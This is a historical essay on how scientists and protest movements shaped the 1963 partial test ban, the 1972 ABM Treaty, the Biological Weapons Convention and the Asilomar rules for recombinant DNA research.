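Declassified records show that American officials were discussing black-box stations in May 1960, two years before the meeting at which British Pugwash says American and Soviet scientists developed the black box. British Pugwash also believes that the meeting influenced the treaty. Pugwash more plausibly helped the idea gain acceptance in Moscow than originated it. In November 1962 the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed black-box stations to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and Khrushchev soon accepted that foreigners could help run them. Rusk doubted that the boxes alone were enough to distinguish a test from an earthquake, and the 1963 treaty did not use them.

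### Appeals and marches

The chemist Linus Pauling preferred to work in public. In 1957 he began an appeal for a complete end to testing. Two thousand American scientists signed it within two weeks, and within a few months the list had grown to 11,000 scientists around the world. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss worries about fallout as ignorance. Pauling also attended the second Pugwash conference in 1958.

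In November 1957 a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), introduced itself with newspaper advertisements calling on all countries to stop testing at once. Its co-founder Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, wrote the text, which described a halt as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) also wanted Britain to give up its own bomb, which no British government has done. CND's marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. In November 1961 Women Strike for Peace demonstrated in dozens of American cities, where many of the marchers spoke as mothers worried about radioactive milk.

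Records of private meetings show that this feeling reached officials. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". The following January John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests while leaving underground ones legal until inspectors could verify a wider ban. Dulles told him the proposal was politically impossible because the world would blame Washington if the talks broke down. Much of the opinion that worried these men was foreign, particularly in Japan, India and Britain, so American marchers were responsible for only part of the effect.

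Public opinion could delay tests more easily than it could prevent them. President Kennedy put off atmospheric testing for months after the Soviet Union resumed it, but he ordered it in April 1962. He worried that one explosion in Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph, so he wanted it moved to the end of the series.

### From moratorium to treaty

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a deal to ban all tests except small underground ones, which the three powers would have suspended while they studied how to detect them. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the remaining points collapsed. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and that October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as Bravo. The two superpowers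 together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, when the protest movement was near its height.

As the talks went on, the hardest dispute was over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

| Date | American and British offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from November |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

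Politics strongly influenced the number of inspections under negotiation. American officials had discussed 100 a year in 1959. The later figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. Better research then showed that there were fewer of these tremors than the Air Force had estimated. By early 1963 Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not accept more than three.

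Each government had reasons not to compromise over two more visits a year, even for a complete ban. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He had some reason to suspect spying, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into Soviet society. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in every environment, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty. Burr and Montford think other problems would have blocked a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

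There was also a misunderstanding about the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three on that basis, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

Cousins helped to repair the damage, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back*. He had first visited Khrushchev in December 1962 at the request of Pope John XXIII, and had also carried a message from Kennedy. In April 1963, at Kennedy's urging, he spent six hours with Khrushchev, who finally accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then proposed a major speech on peace and drafted some of it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, announcing that the United States would hold no more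 atmospheric tests as long as others refrained, and that talks would soon open in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

Cousins led an outsider movement and also served as a private envoy. His contribution is easier to trace than most, because some of his phrases are in the speech and the Kennedy aide Arthur Schlesinger thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. But Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed in secret letters to hold the talks. The speech improved the atmosphere for the talks and may have made an agreement more likely.

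At the end of May 1963, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Western governments had offered one several times, most recently in August 1962, and Khrushchev had always refused. On 2 July he called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This removed the inspection problem, since each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed a text within ten days, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

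The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that there be an active programme of underground tests, better monitoring, and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. The United States kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready for that purpose until 1993. Cousins organised a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

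The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and the ban held after the Soviet Union collapsed. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. SANE and Pauling had asked for an end to all tests, but the final terms were close to what McCone had proposed in 1959 to protect underground testing. An article in The New York Review of Books later called the peace movement's supposed triumph "a bonanza for the military", because the laboratories learned to do underground almost everything they had done above ground. A treaty banning all tests came only in 1996, and the American Senate rejected it in 1999.

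### Explaining the treaty

Wittner gives most of the credit to protest. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises his general thesis that public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, was the critical factor whenever governments limited nuclear weapons. He finds that governments acted more vigorously when the movement peaked. For the test ban, he can also cite officials' private remarks, and Dulles's fit his account well.

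At the same event, David Patterson, a former State Department historian, objected that the movement was only one of several important influences on fairly pragmatic leaders. Stan Riveles, a retired arms-control negotiator, agreed that officials responded to the movement every day, but said they had wide freedom to act and worked to shape public opinion themselves. The tests of 1961 and 1962 support their view, as does the decision to leave underground testing legal, which the movement could not prevent.

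Protest best explains why the treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The American military wanted to test in every environment, and fallout was the main reason to forbid some tests and allow others. Without public alarm about fallout, the governments would have had much less reason to settle for an atmospheric ban when they could not agree on a complete one. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had his own reason to accept that compromise. He told Kennedy in 1962 that the United States could go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

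The political scientist Matthew Evangelista emphasises the influence of scientists who worked across the blocs. According to Abrams's 2001 review of *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista traces Khrushchev's views on a test ban in detail and compares the scientists' influence with other explanations. His argument is plausible for a country where a few trusted advisers could reach the leader but marchers could not. Khrushchev's interest in black boxes fits the argument, but his behaviour in 1963 fits it less well. That March he told the British ambassador that Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring in spies, and in July he withdrew all his concessions on inspection. The scientists had been working on how to verify a complete ban, and the leaders reached agreement by abandoning that goal.

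The historian Paul Rubinson surveyed the evidence in *Pugwash literature review* (2019). Karnofsky, who summarised it for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced international politics, because people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences directly. He also noted that a literature review is not a detailed case study. Rubinson stresses that such influence is hard to establish because the meetings were private and the organisation has no central archive. The negotiators' testimony is useful, but some of them may have belonged to the same circles as the scientists they praised. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) suggests that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. For the 1963 treaty,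 there is better evidence that it changed the climate of opinion.

Other explanations start with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to seek an agreement. The crisis helps to explain the timing, but the West had offered a partial ban two months before it, and the talks were still stuck six months after it. Relations with China may have mattered as much. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing. Khrushchev was quarrelling with the Chinese leadership in July 1963, and the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate it. These motives could have produced some agreement without any marches. They do not explain why the agreement dealt with fallout, since a country could also develop a bomb through underground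 tests, which the treaty allowed.

### The decline of protest

The movement shrank soon after it won the 1963 test ban treaty. Peace Magazine gives several reasons for the decline, which lasted from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Others, like much of the public, took the treaty and better relations with Moscow as signs that the danger had passed. Many moved on to opposing the Vietnam War, and the disarmament groups changed their focus.

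The treaty had also removed the grievance that brought many people into the movement, because underground tests put far less radioactivity into milk. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, all of them underground, and they drew much less protest.

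## Limiting missile defence, 1964 to 1972

The test ban did not limit missiles, and by 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on ways to shoot them down. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors, which in the 1960s also carried nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union had already begun building a system around Moscow. Many American arms-control scientists came to think that such defences would make both countries less safe, even though a defence seems the least objectionable weapon a government could buy.

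### Why a defence could speed an arms race

Their argument starts from deterrence, which depends on each side having enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. If one side builds a missile defence, it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, so the other side adds weapons to restore it. The example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose two countries have 50 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and each thinks it must be able to land 50 warheads to deter the other. Country A then builds 60 interceptors. Country B cannot tell how well they will work, so its planners assume that each one will destroy a warhead. B now needs 50 + 60 = 110 warheads. The cheapest way to get them may be to put three warheads on each missile, which gives B 150. Even if A's defence worked perfectly, 150 − 60 = 90 warheads would land, compared with 50 before A had a defence. If only 20 interceptors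 hit, 130 would land. A also sees that B could now aim three warheads at each of A's 50 missiles, which gives A a reason to build more weapons.

Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose both countries now have 50 three-warhead missiles and 60 interceptors. Neither can stop a full attack of 150 warheads. But if one strikes first and destroys 40 of the other's missiles, the remaining 10 carry only 30 warheads, and the attacker's 60 interceptors might stop them all. Each government then has to worry that the other will be tempted to strike first.

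The Moscow system could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). In 1966 a White House aide, Spurgeon Keeny, thought that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm it. Yet the United States responded to 64 Soviet interceptors by adding thousands of warheads, carried on new missiles with several warheads each, according to the physicist von Hippel's *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025). The interceptors were only part of the reason, since multiple warheads also allowed one missile to hit several targets, and the United States kept deploying them after a treaty had limited the Soviet defence.

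*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) cites critics of the argument, scholars who doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds. Even Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and an opponent of ABM systems, accepted that a defence could be useful if both sides scrapped their offensive missiles, because it could then guard against a few hidden ones.

### How the argument reached Moscow

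The first approach was an official one, made in January 1964 by William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency. Over lunch, he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries could give up major ABM systems. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster put the cost of one such system at $15 billion to $20 billion or more.

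Other Americans made similar appeals to Soviet officials and to scholars in the Pugwash movement. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, recalls collecting these messages as a young diplomat at the Soviet Foreign Ministry. In late 1965 or early 1966 he took them to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who asked the leadership for a full review. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet defence, then summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked, somewhat sarcastically, "how can one forbid defense?" In March 1966 Moscow nevertheless told Dobrynin to explore limits on defences, provided that offensive weapons were limited too. Foster was unenthusiastic about linking the two.

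Timerbaev was writing some forty years later, but if he remembered correctly, part of the Soviet government was taking the idea of limiting missile defences seriously well before its leaders admitted it. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin still spoke against such limits when he met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967.

Soviet and American scientists had their own channel, a small group that had grown out of Pugwash. Donald Brennan, who had sketched a weapons lock for Lev Artsimovich at Cambridge, chaired the American side in 1962. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty took over in 1963 and ran it until 1975, at first with Ford Foundation money, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet side.

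Contact had been limited for three years when Doty (1967) wrote to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara that Kosygin had reportedly approved a new meeting. Nobody at the meeting represented a government, but both governments were paying attention. The Americans consulted officials in Washington before they left, and National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records a widely shared view that the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks. National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a defence official and a KGB colonel on the Soviet side.

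The group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December. The minutes, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), show that the Soviet hosts had already put ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin" on the agenda. Doty argued that each side made cautious estimates of what the other was building and then overreacted. The engineer Jack Ruina added that the Soviet defence had made it hard for Americans to argue against having one of their own.

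Shchukin, one of the chief advocates of the Soviet defence, was there too, and asked whether the Americans meant that ABM systems had led to multiple warheads. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, said yes, and told him that the new Poseidon submarine missile and multiple-warhead land missiles were the American response to the Soviet defence, and perhaps an overreaction.

The Americans had also changed their position. The historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear them discuss offence and defence together, which they had not done at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. But the Vietnam War overshadowed the discussions. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was doing something that might lead to a military confrontation.

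Six months later, on 1 July 1968, the two governments announced that they would negotiate limits on both kinds of weapon. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until late 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed allowing each side at most one or two ABM bases, and the Soviet delegation immediately accepted low limits in principle.

### How much did the scientists matter?

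In the theory of unofficial diplomacy, such meetings can help in two main ways. Participants can explore policies that their governments are not ready to discuss, and they can build trust, which may make an agreement easier to reach. Either way, they need access to the people who decide.

The Americans had the idea of limiting defences before the meetings, but there is evidence that the meetings changed minds. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* traces how the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation went from deep scepticism in January 1964 to some sympathy later that year, after informal conversations with American scientists. Those conversations seem to have mattered more than the formal sessions, and the trust behind them had taken years to build. There is no sign that either government used the group to share information about its own ABM plans.

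Some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading American writing on the subject, so others might have reached it without Pugwash. But those persuaded by reading were unusually independent-minded, and most of what they could read was about American security. An American colleague who could explain in person why an ABM race would harm the Soviet Union was probably more persuasive.

It is much harder to show that the scientists then persuaded their leaders. They had the connections to do so, and Soviet officials later used the stability argument themselves. But hardly any record survives of the advice Soviet leaders received, and officials may have borrowed the argument because Americans liked it. Millionshchikov traced the ABM Treaty to Pugwash proposals in an assessment he drafted in September 1972, quoted in Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*.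 But he gave Pugwash similar credit for five other agreements, and he was reporting to his own academy on a movement he had helped to lead.

Pugwash was probably not necessary for the treaty. Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted an arms agreement with Washington. If they had also concluded that missile defence would not work, they gave up little by limiting it, and American negotiators could have explained the stability argument during the official talks. If their advisers still expected to build a good defence, the scientists' case against it would have mattered far more. The surviving evidence fits both accounts. At the least, the scientists helped prepare the Soviet government for an offer it already had reasons to accept.

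Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, puts more weight on the American experts. He argues that they formed an epistemic community, that the American government chose their theory of arms control as its basis for negotiating, and that the theory then spread to Moscow and into the treaty. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, attribute the community's success partly to its agreement on concrete goals, and recommend that people working on AI policy unite in the same way. But the experts were only partly united. Adler describes several factions with some common ground, and Brennan became a prominent supporter of missile defence. The American government also did not always follow the experts' view, and ordered an ABM system in 1967.

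### The fight in the Senate

Johnson made that decision against technical advice. In January 1967 he had asked the past and current White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build it. Herbert York, who was one of them, later recalled that they all said no. But Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him for not building a defence while the Soviet Union built one. In September McNamara explained in a speech why a large defence would be futile, and then announced a small one against China.

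Some of the advisers took their case to the public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe, who had advised Eisenhower on the test ban, and Richard Garwin, another experienced government consultant, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the planned system with decoys and other cheap devices. Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that he also went to Moscow with Doty's group. In June 1968 the Senate rejected a one-year ban on ABM spending by 52 votes to 34, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* (1968).

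Then the Army chose interceptor sites in the suburbs of large cities. Some interceptors would carry warheads of up to five megatons, about 300 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and residents did not want them nearby. Around Chicago, physicists from the government's Argonne laboratory helped to organise the opposition. In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, replaced the plan with one called Safeguard, which had about a dozen sites, the first of them beside missile bases far from the suburbs.

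The dispute continued after the sites moved. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only ten votes to seven. The Canadian ambassador reported that the losing side would file a minority report, the first against a major defence system that most commentators could remember (University of Toronto's *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*).

On 6 August the full Senate split 50–50 on an amendment from Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, to stop all work on Safeguard while allowing research on other ABM systems. The tie was enough to defeat it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. A second amendment, to bar Safeguard's deployment but allow research on it, then lost 51–49. According to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, Smith would not vote any money for Safeguard, which probably explains why the second amendment got one vote fewer than the first.

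Von Hippel argues that Congress began listening to the scientists once the public was engaged. The dates support him, because the technical case was already in print when the critics lost heavily in June 1968, and they came within a vote of winning after the suburbs had protested. But by then Democrats also no longer had to defend a president of their own party, and the Vietnam War had made many senators more suspicious of the Pentagon. Von Hippel also says that Congress eventually turned against the system, but in August 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against cutting the money for more Safeguard sites.

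The insiders and the residents each supplied something the other lacked. The advisers had privately told Johnson much the same thing in 1967, but he overruled them because he thought refusing a defence was politically riskier than building one. The suburban protests showed politicians that building it could also lose them votes. But most residents objected to the location, and without the scientists' argument the quarrel might have ended when Nixon moved the sites. The scientists gave senators a reason to oppose the system anywhere, and their government experience made it hard to call them ignorant or naive.

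Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, probably in part because some of its members had publicly opposed Safeguard and his plans for a supersonic airliner. Scientists had less access to the White House afterwards as a result.

### The treaty and what it left out

Although the critics lost in 1969, the close vote changed the American negotiating position. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had wanted all twelve Safeguard sites. After the vote they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number, though they had not accepted the stability argument. When Congress looked readier to pay for more sites, they pressed for four American bases to one Soviet base, and the negotiators spent most of a year on the question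 before Nixon settled for equality.

Knopf's finding that protest has little influence on the details of an agreement only partly fits this case, because the opposition affected an important detail, though it did so through the Senate's control of the budget. Safeguard's supporters can also claim some credit. Deputy Defence Secretary Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The Soviet Union might have offered less if the Senate had cancelled Safeguard outright.

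Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents called it immoral to give up a means of protecting the population. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

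An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970 the Americans had offered to ban multiple warheads if inspections were allowed inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet side proposed banning production but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither accepted the other's terms. The United States was already deploying missiles with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. He had been a member of Doty's delegation in December 1967, when Ruina warned that the other side might see multiple warheads as preparation for a first strike.

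The treaty lasted thirty years, surviving Ronald Reagan's plan for a defence partly based in space. One clause allowed either country to leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Officials in Nixon's Defence Department and on his National Security Council staff had insisted on that clause, over Soviet objections, to keep open the option of a larger defence later. President George W. Bush used it in December 2001 to give six months' notice, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

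## Biologists, germ weapons and gene splicing, 1969 to 2026

Biologists who opposed germ weapons had an easier task than the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb and missile defence, which powerful officials were determined to have. Few senior people in Washington had given germ weapons much thought.

In the summer of 1963, Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had explained Pugwash's ideas on inspection the year before, took a post that his colleague Paul Doty had found him at the government's new arms control agency. The agency asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and switched to chemical and biological weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he describes touring Fort Detrick, the Army's germ warfare centre in Maryland. A colonel showed him a tall building with false windows and said that the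 Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

Meselson thought the low cost of germ weapons was the best reason to give them up. The United States already had a nuclear arsenal that hardly anyone could afford to match. Developing a cheap way to kill a city's population would show poorer countries and terrorists how to threaten the country. He also had moral objections, but an official could accept this argument without sharing them.

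Meselson filled his report for the agency with secret information, hoping it would give the report authority. The secrecy instead limited who could read it, and the report was probably forgotten, according to *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a chapter written around 1974 and based largely on interviews with him. For three years he kept working as a consultant and avoided publicity, fearing that it would interest other countries in the weapons. By 1966 American forces were using tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam, and he changed his mind about avoiding publicity.

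He and his Harvard colleague John Edsall organised a petition to President Johnson calling for a high-level review of policy, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first. The organisers approached eminent moderates first, expecting more liberal scientists to follow. On 14 February 1967 they delivered more than 5,000 signatures, including 17 from Nobel Prize winners, according to their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967).

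Donald Hornig, the White House science adviser, took them seriously. In *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Hornig, 1967), a memo he wrote that afternoon, he suggested that Johnson publicly rule out first use, with exceptions for tear gas and herbicides. The Defence Secretary, Robert McNamara, had earlier agreed with such a statement but did not want to fight the Joint Chiefs of Staff over it. Johnson marked neither of the two options Hornig gave him.

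### What moved Nixon

In March 1968 nerve gas drifted from an Army test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The Army took fourteen months to admit responsibility. By early 1969 two television networks had broadcast documentaries on chemical and biological weapons. Richard Nixon had just become president and had no stake in a weapons programme that had grown under Kennedy and Johnson. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was a friend of Meselson's from Harvard. Meselson recalls that they ran into each other at Boston airport and Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" Meselson offered to write him some papers.

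Nixon ordered a review by June, and on 25 November 1969 he renounced biological weapons entirely, along with the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. The formal orders are in Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. Nixon also decided to support a British draft treaty against biological weapons and to ask the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids using chemical or biological weapons in war.

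Meselson took no direct part in the review, though his papers reached Kissinger and he helped organise a conference on the subject that summer. The military case for the weapons was also weak. Germs take a day or more to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review in April. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, although their own forces had little use for it.

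In PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson calls it a myth that the government gave up its germ weapons because they did not work, as some later accounts suggest. In 1968 the Army had tested its germ munitions on caged animals aboard ships in the Pacific, and published accounts describe the munitions as very effective. Meselson's account is compatible with the military's doubts, because a weapon can kill well and still be of little use to a country with nuclear missiles. The weapons' effectiveness also made his argument about cost more pressing, since other countries would have wanted to copy them.

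Meselson never met Nixon and says he does not know his motives, but he says that one of the main arguments in the papers Nixon received was the danger that a cheap weapon would spread. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme, finds that explanation more plausible than the dead sheep, because a chemical weapon had killed them. The sheep and the anger over Vietnam better explain why Nixon held a review than why he gave up germ weapons. He kept tear gas and herbicides, which the petition had most directly opposed, and gave up weapons that American troops were not using.

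Meselson's influence is easiest to see in a smaller decision, about toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Nixon's announcement had left their status unclear, and in February 1970 his staff offered him three choices: keep toxins, keep only those that chemists could synthesise, or renounce them all. Meselson argued in a memo for renouncing them all, borrowing a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Kissinger had recommended the middle option, but Nixon chose the third. By Meselson's account, Kissinger later told him that Nixon cared little about toxins and that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to him. Meselson recalled this private remark very late, but if his recollection is accurate, his clearest success came on the question where Nixon had least to lose.

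He then worked on herbicides from outside the government, leading a commission for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Pentagon refused to tell the commission where its planes had sprayed, but commanders in Vietnam lent the commission helicopters, and it photographed miles of dead mangrove forest. In December 1970 the commission briefed the White House and prepared to publish. On the day the association's annual meeting opened, the White House announced that it would phase out the spraying. Officials may well have wanted to act before the photographs appeared, but the policy had few defenders by then because the American commander and the ambassador in Saigon had already asked for permission to stop destroying crops.

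Meselson had a security clearance and a friend in the White House, and he was willing to organise petitions and talk to Congress. The clearance let him check that secret information did not refute his public arguments. But he had most of these advantages in 1967, when Johnson ignored him. By 1969 the country had a new president, the Army had embarrassed itself, and few people inside the government would fight for the weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had better access in 1949 and lost because the military and Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb.

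### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and 189 countries have now joined. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. That belief made a treaty easier to reach but gave them less reason to insist on checking compliance.

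The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it behind a civilian drug and vaccine agency. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and for years the American biologist Matthew Meselson thought this explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city and found that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year, after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected and described it.

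Meselson points out that the convention does not forbid building factories that could make biological weapons, and Russia's 1992 declaration described Soviet plants as standby facilities. But defectors described the development and production of weapons, which the convention plainly forbids. Outsiders do not know why Soviet leaders went ahead. They may have thought the American renunciation was a trick, or wanted insurance against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. Meselson leans towards the view that a small part of the government ran the programme without serious review, much as the Army had done in the United States.

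Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Meselson blames the American drug manufacturers' association, which he says did not consult its members before opposing factory inspections. The head of the drug company Merck told him afterwards that he would have welcomed inspections. The American renunciation of germ weapons has lasted for 57 years. Meselson believes that many more countries would have built them without it, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most.

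### The letter of 1974

While governments were negotiating the convention, biologists were learning to move genes between species. They used enzymes to cut DNA at particular points and joined pieces from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. If they attached a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA inside a bacterium, the bacterium would copy the new gene along with its own each time it divided.

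Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had combined the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in animals with other DNA. The next step was to put it into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that the bacteria might infect people and spread tumour genes. Berg could not be sure that Pollack was wrong, so he held off.

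Berg's restraint did not stop other scientists from pursuing similar work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to put new genes into *E. coli* with plasmids, and other scientists began asking for the materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and that he was "really shocked."

Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, then appealed to the whole field. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published that July, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

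- giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They also urged caution with other animal DNA. They called for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

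According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. Berg's group had several advantages over Leo Szilard, who had tried something similar with nuclear research in 1939 and failed. No war was approaching, and scientists could still do most of their other work. The signatories included leaders of the field, and some controlled materials that others needed. Berg's group also asked for a pause of months, with a date for reconsidering it.

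### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers also invited lawyers and 16 journalists. Nearly all the scientists worked in molecular biology or related fields, and hardly anyone represented technicians or people living near the laboratories.

The organisers left biological warfare and the alteration of human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. This made agreement easier, but it also meant that the participants, who included Soviet scientists, did not discuss germ weapons at a time when the Soviet programme was starting to use genetic engineering.

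Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new restrictions. Others feared that any rules would be arbitrary because nobody had measured the risks. On the last evening the lawyers explained that laboratories could face expensive lawsuits if someone fell ill, and the next morning a large majority voted for controls.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Low-risk work, for example, required limited access to the laboratory and safety cabinets for procedures likely to throw droplets into the air. The scientists said a few experiments should wait, including those with genes from the most dangerous microbes. They also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would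 be less dangerous.

In the summer of 1976, NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines that set a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK) for each type of experiment.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
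| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one in 100 million should survive outside |
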